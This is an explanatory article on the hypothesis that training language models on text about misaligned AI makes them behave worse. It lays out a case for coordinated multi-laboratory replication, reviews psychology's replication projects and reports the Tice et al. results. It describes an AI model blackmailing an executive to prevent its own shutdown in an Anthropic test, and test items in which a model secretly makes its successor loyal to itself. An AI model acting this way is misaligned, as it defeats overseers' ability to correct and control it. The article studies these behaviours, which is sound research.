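# Coordinated multi-laboratory replication of self-fulfilling misalignment experiments

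## What is self-fulfilling misalignment, and why repeat the experiments in several laboratories?

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training a language model on text depicting misaligned AI makes the model behave in a more misaligned way. Misaligned behaviour goes against what a system's developers and users intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Language models, which chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. That text includes a lot of writing about AI, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its makers.

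In *Agentic misalignment*, for example, the AI company Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude handled email at a fictional firm. The messages revealed that an executive planned to wipe the system at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, written for a general audience, describes two explanations the company later considered. The last stage of training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or the behaviour might have come from the earlier training on internet text and the last stage had failed to discourage it. Anthropic settled on the second. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), proposes that the model continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, and that it had most likely learned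 from science fiction how an AI character acts in one.

A company can find out which stage of training introduced a behaviour by comparing models from different stages. Showing that stories about AI in particular caused the behaviour is harder, because the company would have to train a second model without those stories and keep everything else the same.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the hypothesis its current form in a March 2025 essay. He announced it on the forum LessWrong, under the user name TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. His claim is about a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge. A capable model may well find out that deception exists, whatever its developers leave out of the training data. Turner worries that training on statements that AI deceives could strengthen the model's tendency to deceive.

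In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He suspects this because much of the misbehaviour that researchers now observe resembles what blog posts and papers had predicted. The predictions may simply have been correct, researchers may look only for the behaviours they expect, or the predictions may have entered the training data and helped to cause the behaviour. Observing finished models is unlikely to show which explanation is right, because large models all train on much the same internet text. Training otherwise identical models on different text would provide better evidence.

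Turner asked first for a dataset to measure existing models, then for a small-scale comparison of remedies, and then for a large-scale trial at an industry laboratory. Each step depends on encouraging results from the one before, so a mistake in the early, cheap experiments would carry through to the expensive ones.

### Where text about AI enters training

Developers build a language model in stages. They first collect and clean data, which includes removing duplicates and filtering out some harmful content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The first and longest training stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. For general-purpose models, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model predicts wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers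 that set the strength of the connections inside it. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no fixed role as an assistant.

AI-portrayal text is any training text, factual or fictional, that describes how AI systems behave. Most of it enters at pretraining as part of the web data, and nobody selects it piece by piece. It includes novels, film summaries, news reports, forum arguments and safety research. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It used a blocklist to find AI-portrayal text, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The blocklist caught general discussion of AI as well as portrayals of hostile machines, so the share that depicts misaligned AI must be smaller.

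*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that descriptions of misaligned AI could lead a model to act misaligned through out-of-context reasoning. The model learns a general statement during training, such as that powerful AI systems tend to be misaligned, and later acts in line with it even though no training example demonstrated the behavior. Transformer describes a simpler route through role-play, in which a prompt resembles a story about a scheming AI and the model plays the scheming character because that is the most likely continuation.

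Midtraining is a shorter stage after pretraining that continues text prediction on selected data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition. They use it for training that keeps some general text in the mix, and they call training on specialised text alone continued pretraining. Experiments on AI-portrayal text already differ on this point. Tice and colleagues made their synthetic documents about AI roughly 1% of the midtraining data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used documents from the same collection as the only training data in a stage it also calls midtraining. Two laboratories could therefore both agree to "add the documents at midtraining" and follow quite different procedures.

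Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on conversations, preferences or rewarded tasks. The sample conversations are also a kind of text that portrays AI, since they show an AI answering people. Developers can also add documents just before this stage. For example, Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, before training them on chat transcripts.

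Critics of the hypothesis focus mostly on post-training. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems slip out of human control, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. The group expects power-seeking to come mainly from rewards for success at hard tasks, which would push a model towards getting its way regardless of what it had read about AI. It also expects post-training to take a growing share of computing power and guesses, without claiming to have a formal argument, that post-training's influence over values will grow as a result. To answer this objection, an experiment has to measure the effect after post-training as well as in the base model.

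### What developers and writers would do with the answer

If the effect is real, developers could respond in several ways. The Google DeepMind paper suggests filtering "AI doom" text out of the training data, but warns that this may make the model somewhat less capable in general. Developers could also keep the text and label it, so that a model learns to treat stories of harmful AI as bad examples. Or they could add large numbers of stories in which AI systems behave well. The AI Futures Project has doubts about the hypothesis but calls this the good news in it, since good portrayals should help if bad ones do harm.

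A wrong answer would do harm in either direction. If the effect is real and large, developers who ignore it leave a cheap safety measure unused. If it is an artefact, developers who act on it may strip out knowledge that a model needs, since a model can hardly help researchers prevent deception without knowing how it works. Google DeepMind's answer to that problem is a separate model for alignment research, under heavier safeguards. Some filtering would make sense even if the hypothesis were false. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, told Transformer that removing discussion of security measures would force a model to work out for itself how to subvert them, and it would then make mistakes that people could catch.

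The answer also matters to people who write about AI. Some readers of *AI 2027* told the AI Futures Project to stop publishing such scenarios because they might cause the outcome they describe. The AI Futures Project replied that one more text would make little difference, and that if the effect proved serious, the remedy would be to clean the training data, since nobody could stop everyone from writing such texts. But it also reported one expert's view that texts naming a specific AI model might carry more risk, because a later model could identify with the one described.

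Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, made this point in a comment on Turner's LessWrong post and asked for a disclaimer. Turner at first declined. He said that whether people should have produced such text is an empirical question, since public discussion does harm if the effect is strong and developers do nothing about it. He then added a notice saying that the intervention should be in AI training, not in human conversation. Another commenter, Martin Randall, observed that developers can learn to filter such text only if somebody first writes about the danger. The debate has since spread beyond specialists. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) discussed Anthropic's account that November and asked how people might improve the "imagination diet" of their machines.

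### How an experiment measures the effect

An arm is one experimental condition, such as training with added documents about misaligned AI, and a comparison needs at least two arms. A training run is one complete training of one model in one arm. In each run, the computer draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the data. A number called the seed fixes those random choices, so two runs with the same data and different seeds produce different models.

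To compare the arms, researchers use an evaluation suite, a fixed set of test items with fixed prompts and scoring rules. One item from Tice and colleagues puts the model in charge of designing its own successor. The model can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values without evaluators noticing. The misalignment rate is the share of items on which a model chooses or produces the misaligned response. For example, a model that does so on 400 of 1,000 items has a rate of 40%.

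Suppose that the arm with added text scores 50% and the arm without it 40%. The effect size is then 10 percentage points. Psychologists often use a different scale, Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual values spread:

d = (average of arm 1 − average of arm 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For language models, d depends heavily on what counts as an individual value. If each value is a single answer, scored 0 or 1, the standard deviation here is about 0.5, so a ten-point difference gives a d of about 0.2. If each value is the rate from a whole training run, and runs within an arm have a standard deviation of 4 points, the same difference gives a d of 2.5. Laboratories that want to combine their results therefore have to agree on the unit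 first.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance alone. For a rate p measured on n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 4,000 questions and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 48.5% to 51.5%. If the measurement were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.

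The narrow interval in this example reflects how precisely the questions measured one particular model. Only more runs can show how a second model from the same recipe would score. With five runs per arm and the same 4-point spread, the interval around the 10-point difference would be roughly 4 to 16 points. With one run per arm, nobody can calculate this interval, because estimating a spread takes at least two values.

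### Why one team's result is not enough

Most experiments on this hypothesis train one model per condition. Tice and colleagues report standard errors across eight versions of the prompt, which vary the wording and the order of the answers, but they give all eight to the same trained model. They acknowledge that they could not afford to train with several seeds, and cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if someone had checked it on choices about deception and shutdown, at this scale and with these documents. OpenAI also trained one model per condition. Repetition is easier with small models. Liu and colleagues, whose largest model had a billion parameters, averaged over five seeds.

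Running more seeds within one team would deal with chance variation between runs, but not with the peculiarities of that team's dataset and test. Particular language models wrote the documents, in particular styles and about particular dilemmas, and another team's stories might have a larger or smaller effect. A choice between two written options may reveal little about what a model does with real tools on a long task, and if the test questions resemble the added documents, scores may reflect familiarity with those documents. One team with one dataset and one test therefore can't separate the general effect of text that portrays AI from the effect of its own materials.

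Independent follow-ups are less helpful if every team changes several things at once. OpenAI reused the original documents but changed the model, the way the documents were added and the post-training procedure, and it ran extra tests. Such studies show how widely a finding holds. But if two of them disagree, nobody can tell which change is responsible, and any agreement may be due to the shared documents. In a coordinated replication, several laboratories hold most of the design fixed, vary the rest on purpose, and combine their results in one analysis.

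Coordinated replication also guards against selective reporting, which means publishing results that show an effect and leaving out the rest. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team may have dozens of tests, prompts and saved versions of each model to choose from. If it runs twenty independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The same thing happens across a field when teams that find nothing don't publish. Researchers usually protect against this with preregistration, a dated public record of their hypotheses, methods and analysis made before the data exist. In the 2010s, psychologists combined preregistration with coordination across laboratories, notably to retest ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use.

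## What did coordinated replication do in psychology?

Psychologists developed two main forms of coordinated replication. In a registered replication report, many laboratories repeat one published experiment. In a Many Labs project, they repeat several experiments, often in a single session with each participant. In both forms, every laboratory follows the same protocol, a written plan of the procedure and analysis.

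### From proposal to publication

Registered replication reports were introduced partly because journals preferred new findings, which gave researchers little reason to repeat old experiments and made the results hard to publish. The Association for Psychological Science publishes these reports, and its guide, *Registered Replication Reports*, describes a procedure in which the journal commits, before anyone collects data, to publishing the results.

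A team first picks a published experiment and writes down exactly how it will repeat it and analyse the results. The journal sends this plan to the original researchers for review. Published methods sections leave things out, and the original researchers can point out missing details while the team can still add them to the protocol. The same objections are less convincing when raised only after the replication has found no effect, because they sound like excuses.

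Once the editors accept the plan, they post it publicly and other laboratories can apply to join. The editors check each laboratory's own plan against the protocol. Every laboratory then runs the same procedure on its own participants and writes a short account of its results. The journal publishes all the results, whatever they are, in one article. A figure shows each laboratory's effect and a pooled estimate, which is a weighted average of those effects. The laboratories post their data publicly, and the original researchers can publish a short commentary. The Association for Psychological Science asks authors to focus on the size of the pooled effect and not to sort the laboratories into successes and failures.

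Accepting the plan early guards against selective reporting by the team and the journal. Because the laboratories use identical materials, any difference between their results must come from chance, the participants, the setting or how carefully staff followed the protocol.

### How the pooling works

Suppose that laboratory i finds an effect d_i, measured as Cohen's d. Its sampling variance v_i is the square of the standard error, so it is small when the laboratory has many participants. If every laboratory were measuring exactly the same true effect, the best average would give each one a weight of 1/v_i. A random-effects analysis drops that assumption. It treats the true effect as varying from one laboratory to the next, with a variance called τ² (tau squared). The pooled estimate is then:

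pooled d = Σ(w_i × d_i) / Σw_i, where w_i = 1/(v_i + τ²)

Its standard error is 1/√Σw_i, which shrinks as laboratories join.

In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), one laboratory had 153 usable participants and found a d of −0.29, with a sampling variance of about 0.03. Another had 22 participants and found a d of 0.83, with a sampling variance of about 0.20. The variance between laboratories, τ², was close to zero, so the larger laboratory received 6.1% of the total weight and the smaller one 0.9%, a ratio of about seven to one. With a τ² of 0.10, the ratio would have been little more than two to one. When laboratories really differ, a very large sample at one of them gives a precise estimate for that laboratory but not much information about the others.

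The square root of τ² is easier to interpret, because it is on the same scale as the effect. If the average effect is 0.30 and τ is 0.10, about 95% of laboratories have a true effect between 0.10 and 0.50. Researchers call this real variation heterogeneity. They often report it as I², the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences and not from chance:

I² = τ² / (τ² + v), where v is a typical sampling variance

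I² can mislead because it depends on how many people each laboratory tests. For small effects and two equal groups, v is roughly 4 divided by the number of participants. If τ is 0.10, I² would be about 17% with 80 participants per laboratory and about 71% with 1,000, even though the true effects vary by the same amount in both cases. A third statistic, Cochran's Q, squares each laboratory's distance from the pooled estimate, divides it by that laboratory's sampling variance, and adds up the results. If the results of k laboratories differ only by chance, Q should be near k − 1.

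### The Many Labs projects

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) reported the first Many Labs project in *Investigating variation in replicability*. They recruited teams through an online forum, a mailing list and personal contacts. Each team agreed to test at least 80 people and to post a video of its procedure. The project collected 36 samples with 6,344 participants. Twenty-five samples came from the United States and 11 from other countries. Teams collected 27 of the samples in a laboratory and 9 online. Participants used a web browser to complete short versions of 12 studies, which tested 13 effects, mostly in random order.

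Ten of the 13 effects replicated, one (imagined contact) had weak support, and the other two were almost exactly zero. The table lists seven of the effects, with figures from Klein and colleagues.

| Effect | What the original study found | Original d | Pooled d | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed or forbidden | More people refuse to "allow" speeches against democracy than agree to "forbid" them | 0.65 | 1.96 | 76% |
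| Gambler's fallacy | People who see three sixes assume that the dice had already rolled many times | 0.69 | 0.61 | 23% |
| Gain or loss framing | People take more risks when a choice mentions deaths instead of lives saved | 1.13 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Sunk costs | People are likelier to go to a freezing football match if they paid for the ticket | 0.23 | 0.27 | 9% |
| Imagined contact | Imagining a talk with a Muslim stranger makes people more willing to have one | 0.86 | 0.13 | 21% |
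| Flag priming | Seeing the American flag makes Americans more conservative | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Currency priming | Seeing a faint picture of money makes people more supportive of the social system | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0% |

For the 12 effects with a known original size, the median d fell from about 0.75 in the original studies to about 0.5 in the replications. Some individual effects were larger in the replications and others were smaller, as the first two framing effects in the table show.

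The sunk-cost result shows why a count of successes is a poor summary. The pooled data showed a clear effect, but the effect was statistically significant in only half of the 36 individual samples. Someone who read the laboratories' results one by one would have concluded that the evidence was evenly split.

Klein and colleagues found that results depended very little on where and how a team collected its data, though many researchers had expected a large influence. The intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely results from the same group resemble one another, was 0.75 for results on the same effect and 0.005 for results from the same sample. Neither a sample's location (American or foreign) nor its setting (online or in a laboratory) ever explained more than 2.2% of the variation in people's answers. The largest effects varied most between sites. One of these,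 in which people's guesses shift towards a suggested number, had an I² of 91% when the question was about the population of Chicago, perhaps because some samples knew more about Chicago than others. Even so, the effect was significant and in the expected direction in all 36 samples.

The second project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), repeated 28 published findings with protocols that had passed peer review in advance. It ran each protocol in about half of its 125 samples, which came from 36 countries and territories and included 15,305 participants. Fifteen findings (54%) produced a significant effect in the original direction. The median effect size (d) was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications. Twenty-one effects were smaller than in the original studies and seven were larger. Nine of the 28 pointed in the opposite direction.

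Sites again differed less than many people had expected. Eleven of the 28 effects showed statistically significant heterogeneity, and most of those were among the largest effects. Only one had a τ above 0.20, and eight more had a τ of around 0.10. Of the effects that averaged close to zero, only one varied significantly from site to site. This counts against the idea that a failed effect is strong in some places and reversed in others, since the results would then have been widely scattered around zero. The tests could still have missed small differences between sites, because the average sample had only about 120 people.

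These findings have limits. For the first project, Klein and colleagues chose effects that were quick to test, simple in design and suitable for a web browser, which left out experiments that need an elaborate staged situation. Most of their participants also lived in fairly rich, Western societies. And the low variation between campuses was measured in people answering questionnaires, so AI developers cannot use it to estimate how much one training run differs from the next.

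The proportion of effects that replicate depends heavily on which effects the organisers pick. According to an overview by Klein (2018), the third Many Labs project replicated only three of ten effects. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested a much broader set of 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The replications were large enough to have a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, and 151 of the claims (55%) replicated.

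### Hidden moderators

A moderator is anything that changes the size of an effect, such as the participants' nationality or the wording of an instruction. When a replication finds no effect, defenders of the original study can argue that a hidden moderator, a difference nobody noticed, made the effect disappear. Mitchell (2014) went further in *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications*, arguing that failed replications have no meaningful scientific value. Mitchell reasoned that so many practical mistakes can ruin an experiment that the most likely explanation for any failed replication is that the replicator made one.

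The first Many Labs project is good evidence against the charge that the replicating teams were generally incompetent. The teams that found no flag-priming effect also found the framing effect, the sunk-cost effect and eight others, with the same participants in the same session. If staff had mishandled the sessions or participants had paid no attention, those effects should have been weaker too.

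That reply doesn't rule out a moderator that affects flag priming alone. Klein and colleagues therefore tested some moderators that the original researchers had suggested, asking participants how strongly they identified as American and how conservative or Republican they thought the typical American was. The effect didn't vary significantly with any of the answers. They also looked separately at people who had seen the flag before any other task, in case an earlier task had interfered, and again found nothing.

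Hidden moderators do exist, however. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) describe a case from their own work on how people learn categories. The original study found an effect size of d = 1.49, but the first replication found only 0.17. Over four more replications, the researchers eliminated a few minor differences between their procedure and the original, such as how varied the example objects were, and the last replication found 0.71. Their theory gave no reason to expect any of these details to matter.

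The objection is worth taking seriously when it identifies a testable difference. Mitchell's version identifies none, and if every failed replication were proof of its own mistakes, no replication could count against an effect. Klein's overview lists a fourth Many Labs project, still in preparation at the time, that tested the role of expertise. It compared replications designed with experts to versions that laboratories developed in-house, all testing a theory about how people react to reminders of death.

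### Ego depletion: a large effect comes into doubt

Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the theory of ego depletion in 1998. They proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just exerted self-control have less of that resource left for the next task. Researchers usually test this with two tasks. Half of the participants start with a task that demands self-control, and the other half start with an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that needs self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

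In 2010, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and two colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It covered 198 tests from 83 studies, and they concluded that the effect was reliable, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* gives the average d as 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.67.

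Evan Carter and Michael McCullough then reanalysed the same data. They suspected that small studies had been published mainly when they happened to find large effects. To correct for this, they plotted each study's effect against its standard error, drew a line through the points, and read off the effect where the standard error would be zero, as if a study had unlimited participants. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports, in a summary of the dispute, that this correction removed the positive effect and left a slightly negative estimate. In 2015 Carter and other colleagues published new meta-analyses with stricter entry rules and some unpublished studies. They found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardised test. For every other kind of task, the average effect was "indistinguishable from zero".

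Reanalyzing the old studies could not settle the question, because nobody knew how many unpublished results were missing or how well the corrections worked. New data collected under a fixed plan could avoid both problems. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) reports one such study, preregistered and run in a single laboratory. The study used a common task in which people watch a video while trying to control their attention, and it found no effect.

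### The 2016 registered replication report

Hagger and Chatzisarantis, whose own meta-analysis was now in doubt, proposed a registered replication report. They chose an experiment published in 2014 by Chandra Sripada, Daniel Kessler and John Jonides, which was easy to standardise because it ran entirely on a computer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* explains that Sripada and Kessler helped write the protocol and that an editor checked each laboratory's plan against it.

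Participants first saw words and pressed a button whenever a word contained the letter "e". In the depletion condition, they had to avoid pressing it if the "e" was near another vowel. Everyone then saw sets of three digits and had to press the key for the digit that differed from the other two. The answer to 121 is 2, which is in second place. The answer to 112 is also 2, but it is in third place, so people must resist being misled by its position. Ego depletion should make people slower and less consistent on sets like 112.

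Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, combined the results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. The pooled effect size was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The upper limit is about a quarter of the effect that the 2010 meta-analysis reported.

*Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016), a reply to critics, reports that all but one of the participating laboratories had predicted a substantial effect beforehand, so they had not set out to debunk the theory. Only three laboratories found an effect that differed from zero, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The paper calls the variation between laboratories moderate, but adds that an I² below 40% may be unimportant and that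 the Q test was not significant.

Sripada and colleagues accepted that the report had failed to reproduce their result. They warned against drawing conclusions about the whole theory, because ego-depletion tasks vary widely and may rely on different mental processes. They also looked separately at the English-speaking laboratories, where d was 0.14, but their analysis still favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that participants' language had made no significant difference and that an effect of 0.14 would be trivial in any case.

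### Did the computer task deplete anyone?

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs raised a more basic objection in a commentary published with the report. They doubted that the letter "e" task had depleted anyone's self-control. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, a commentary with the same title as the report, explains how the task differed from the one Baumeister's team had invented. In the original version, people in the depletion condition first crossed out every "e" on a page until this became a habit, then received a second page with more complicated rules and text that was hard to read. The computer version kept the complicated rules but left out the stage that built the habit, so Baumeister and Vohs argued that participants had "nothing to override". They also cited participants' ratings of their own fatigue as a sign that the task had failed.

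Hagger and Chatzisarantis had some sympathy with this point but did not think it invalidated the experiment. They argued that the task still required self-control, because participants were under time pressure and had to stop themselves from pressing the button as soon as they saw an "e". Other researchers had used similar tasks without the habit stage, and the task lasted about as long as many that had produced the effect before. Hagger and Chatzisarantis stressed that their report was only one piece of evidence and said they still believed ego depletion was real and similar to mental fatigue. They called for more large replications with a variety of tasks.

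The review by the original authors had worked as intended, because nobody could plausibly say that the laboratories had run the 2014 experiment badly. But that review covered only whether the replication was faithful, not whether the 2014 experiment was a good test of the theory. The objection that it was a poor test might have been more convincing if somebody had raised it when the 2014 study appeared to support ego depletion.

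### Tests with other tasks

Vohs then led a new project designed to meet her own objection. Vohs and colleagues did not copy any single study. They asked experts on ego depletion to suggest tasks that captured the theory well and then asked the participating laboratories which of these would work best. Each of the 36 laboratories chose one of two protocols:

- In the E-task protocol, people crossed out letters on paper, this time with the habit-building page. The researchers then measured how long they persisted with tracing puzzles, most of which were impossible to solve.
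- In the writing protocol, people wrote a story about a recent trip, and those in the depletion condition could not use any word containing "a" or "n". They then answered questions that require careful estimation, such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

The team also took precautions against its own biases. The laboratories sent their data to a researcher with no previous involvement in the topic, who switched the labels on the main results before passing the data on. The project's leaders saw no data until independent analysts had run the planned tests.

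The project tested 3,531 people. The pooled d was 0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.14), and I² was only 2.5%. The data were about four times more likely under the hypothesis of no effect than under the hypothesis of an effect around 0.30.

This time the first task clearly demanded effort. People in the depletion condition rated it as harder than controls did, with a d of 0.46 for the E-task and 3.09 for the writing task. If earlier tests had failed because their tasks were too easy, the writing protocol should have produced the larger depletion effect. It produced a d of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the E-task. The comparison is imperfect because the two protocols also used different second tasks, and one may have been more sensitive to depletion.

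Vohs and colleagues did find some hints of an effect. People in the depletion condition gave up on the puzzles about 27 seconds sooner than those in the other condition, who lasted roughly 17 minutes on average. The effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue after the first task, although the team treated that analysis as exploratory. The preregistered exclusion rules removed 1,068 people, or 30% of the sample, for reasons that included making too many errors and using a phone during the study. With everyone included, the effect rose to d = 0.08 and became statistically significant. Preregistration stops researchers from bending the rules later, but it also commits them to rules that turn out badly. The team wrote that they should perhaps have planned to relax some of the rules if exclusions passed a limit such as 20%, and that more pilot testing might have revealed the problem.

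In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021) repeated a different experiment in 12 laboratories with 1,775 participants. They found a small but significant effect (d = 0.10), which rose to 0.16 when they excluded people who might have answered the second task at random.

These three results agree more closely than the arguments around them suggest. Pooling them with the formula above gives a d of about 0.07, with an interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.12. The calculation is rough because it estimates the sampling variance for Dang's project from its sample size, but it suggests that a very small effect may exist. An experiment would need about 3,200 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.07, compared with about 40 for an effect of 0.62. If the true effect is near 0.07, an experiment with 40 people per condition would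 reach significance about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if there were no effect. So many small studies therefore seem unlikely to have found the effect without selective reporting, unless their tasks really did produce much larger effects.

Some researchers still take that last possibility seriously. Englert and Bertrams (2021) titled their response to Vohs's project *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reported another negative result using data from the third Many Labs project. In December 2024, *Cognitive Reserve?* still described the debate as spirited but judged that the weak evidence undermined Baumeister's theory.

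### Why replications find smaller effects than meta-analyses

The gap between 0.62 and 0.04 was unusually wide, but gaps of this kind are common. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) found 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a multi-laboratory replication. On average, the meta-analysis gave an effect about three times as large as the replication did. Standard corrections for publication bias did not close the gap. They blamed selective reporting and concluded that the corrections do not work well enough.

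Lewis and colleagues reanalysed the same data and thought that this conclusion assumed what it set out to prove. The corrections would also leave a gap if the two methods were measuring effects that really do differ. To find the most that publication bias could explain, they treated every significant result in the expected direction as suspect and averaged only the rest. This was possible for 13 of the 15 effects, and it cut the average d from 0.39 to 0.17. For 62% of these effects, the remaining studies still gave a larger estimate than the replication did. The method assumes that journals select results for being significant and positive, and not for being especially large.

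Effects that were larger in the meta-analyses also tended to be larger in the replications. The correlation was 0.72, but it was based on only 15 effects, so its confidence interval is wide, from 0.32 to 0.90.

Part of the gap may come from the use of identical materials. A researcher who studies one effect for years will often adapt the experiment to local participants, while a multi-laboratory replication usually gives everyone the same version. Lewis and colleagues point to the imagined-contact effect from the first Many Labs project. In the original study, British students imagined meeting a British Muslim. In the replication, nearly every site asked about Muslims, although prejudice against Muslims probably varies across the nine countries where the sites were located. The site in Turkey asked about Christians instead. Choosing a group to suit each site might have produced a larger effect,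 but nobody has tested this, and Lewis and colleagues regard much of the gap as unexplained.

In a coordinated project, identical materials make laboratories easier to compare but may suit some of them badly. Vohs's project used two protocols partly for this reason, and a difference between their results would have been informative.

### What follows when the pooled effect is near zero

A pooled estimate near zero with a narrow interval limits how large the effect could plausibly be under one protocol. After 2016, it was unreasonable to expect the letter "e" task to change performance on the digit task by more than about 0.15 in the average laboratory. Reporting this limit is more useful than saying the replication "failed", because a planner can compare the limit with the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

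Drawing conclusions about a theory from results with one protocol is harder. It requires some evidence that the first task did what it was meant to do, which is why Vohs's team measured effort. The theory must also specify which tasks should work. Vohs and colleagues observe that theories of ego depletion generally do not, so supporters can always propose another task. Each new null result with a different task makes that defence less plausible but does not rule it out. Their preregistered conclusion was therefore only that depletion is "not as reliable or robust as previously assumed".

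The same reasoning would apply to self-fulfilling misalignment. If several laboratories added the same documents about misaligned AI to the same training recipe and found no change in the misalignment rate, developers could put an upper limit on how much those documents affect the rate under that recipe. They would still need to check that the models had learned what the documents said.

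## What is the evidence that text about AI shapes how models behave?

People usually discuss self-fulfilling misalignment as a single hypothesis, but it contains four claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

- Ordinary web text about AI makes models more misaligned.
- Adding text about misaligned AI makes them more misaligned still.
- Adding text about well-behaved AI makes them less misaligned.
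- These effects survive post-training.

Developers can act on some of these claims without the others. Filtering stories about AI out of the training data only makes sense if ordinary web text does harm, but adding stories about well-behaved AI could work even if that text is harmless.

### One recipe, four kinds of training data

Tice and colleagues tested all four claims in one experiment, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and midtrained it on another 50 billion. The four main arms used the same design but differed in their training text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team used its blocklist to remove most documents about AI and replaced them with other web documents. The remaining two trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents,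 which made up about 1% of the data.

Two inexpensive language models wrote these documents as news features, research papers, film summaries and similar texts. In each one, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. It takes the misaligned action in the negative documents and the aligned action in the positive ones. In the positive documents, the AI often considers the misaligned action before rejecting it.

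The evaluation suite has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 Article questions from blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety, and 1,503 Textbook questions from an AI safety textbook. The team based its synthetic documents only on the Article scenarios, so the Textbook questions test whether an effect carries over to scenarios the documents did not cover. The team also checked the questions with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, which easily recognised the misaligned actions. It chose them less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

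The table gives the misalignment rates before post-training.

| Arm | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered web text | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with negative text added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with positive text added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% reflects only a slight preference for aligned actions over misaligned ones.

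### What the error bars measure

The standard errors for these figures are 2 percentage points or less. They measure how much a score varies across eight versions of the prompt (four layouts, each with two answer orders), but not how much it would vary if someone trained the same model again.

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, and relied on earlier research as evidence that the random seed matters little. They also tracked misalignment rates at regular points during midtraining. But they suggest that changing the order of the data may have affected their models' general abilities. The model trained with positive text scored 55% on a test of physical common sense, compared with 66% for the unfiltered model. If the order of the data can cause part of a gap like that, it could also affect answers about deception and shutdown.

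The larger differences in the table could withstand much more of this variation than the smaller ones. With one run per arm, a difference is twice its standard error when the standard deviation between runs is the difference divided by 2.8. For the 36-point drop with positive text, that standard deviation is about 13 points, which would be a lot of variation. It is about 5 points for the 14-point drop from filtering and only about 2 points for the 6-point rise with negative text.

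### Ordinary web text

Filtering out ordinary web text about AI lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 31% on the Article questions and from 40% to 22% on the Textbook questions. This is direct evidence that such text raises misalignment, and the effect was at least as large on the Textbook questions.

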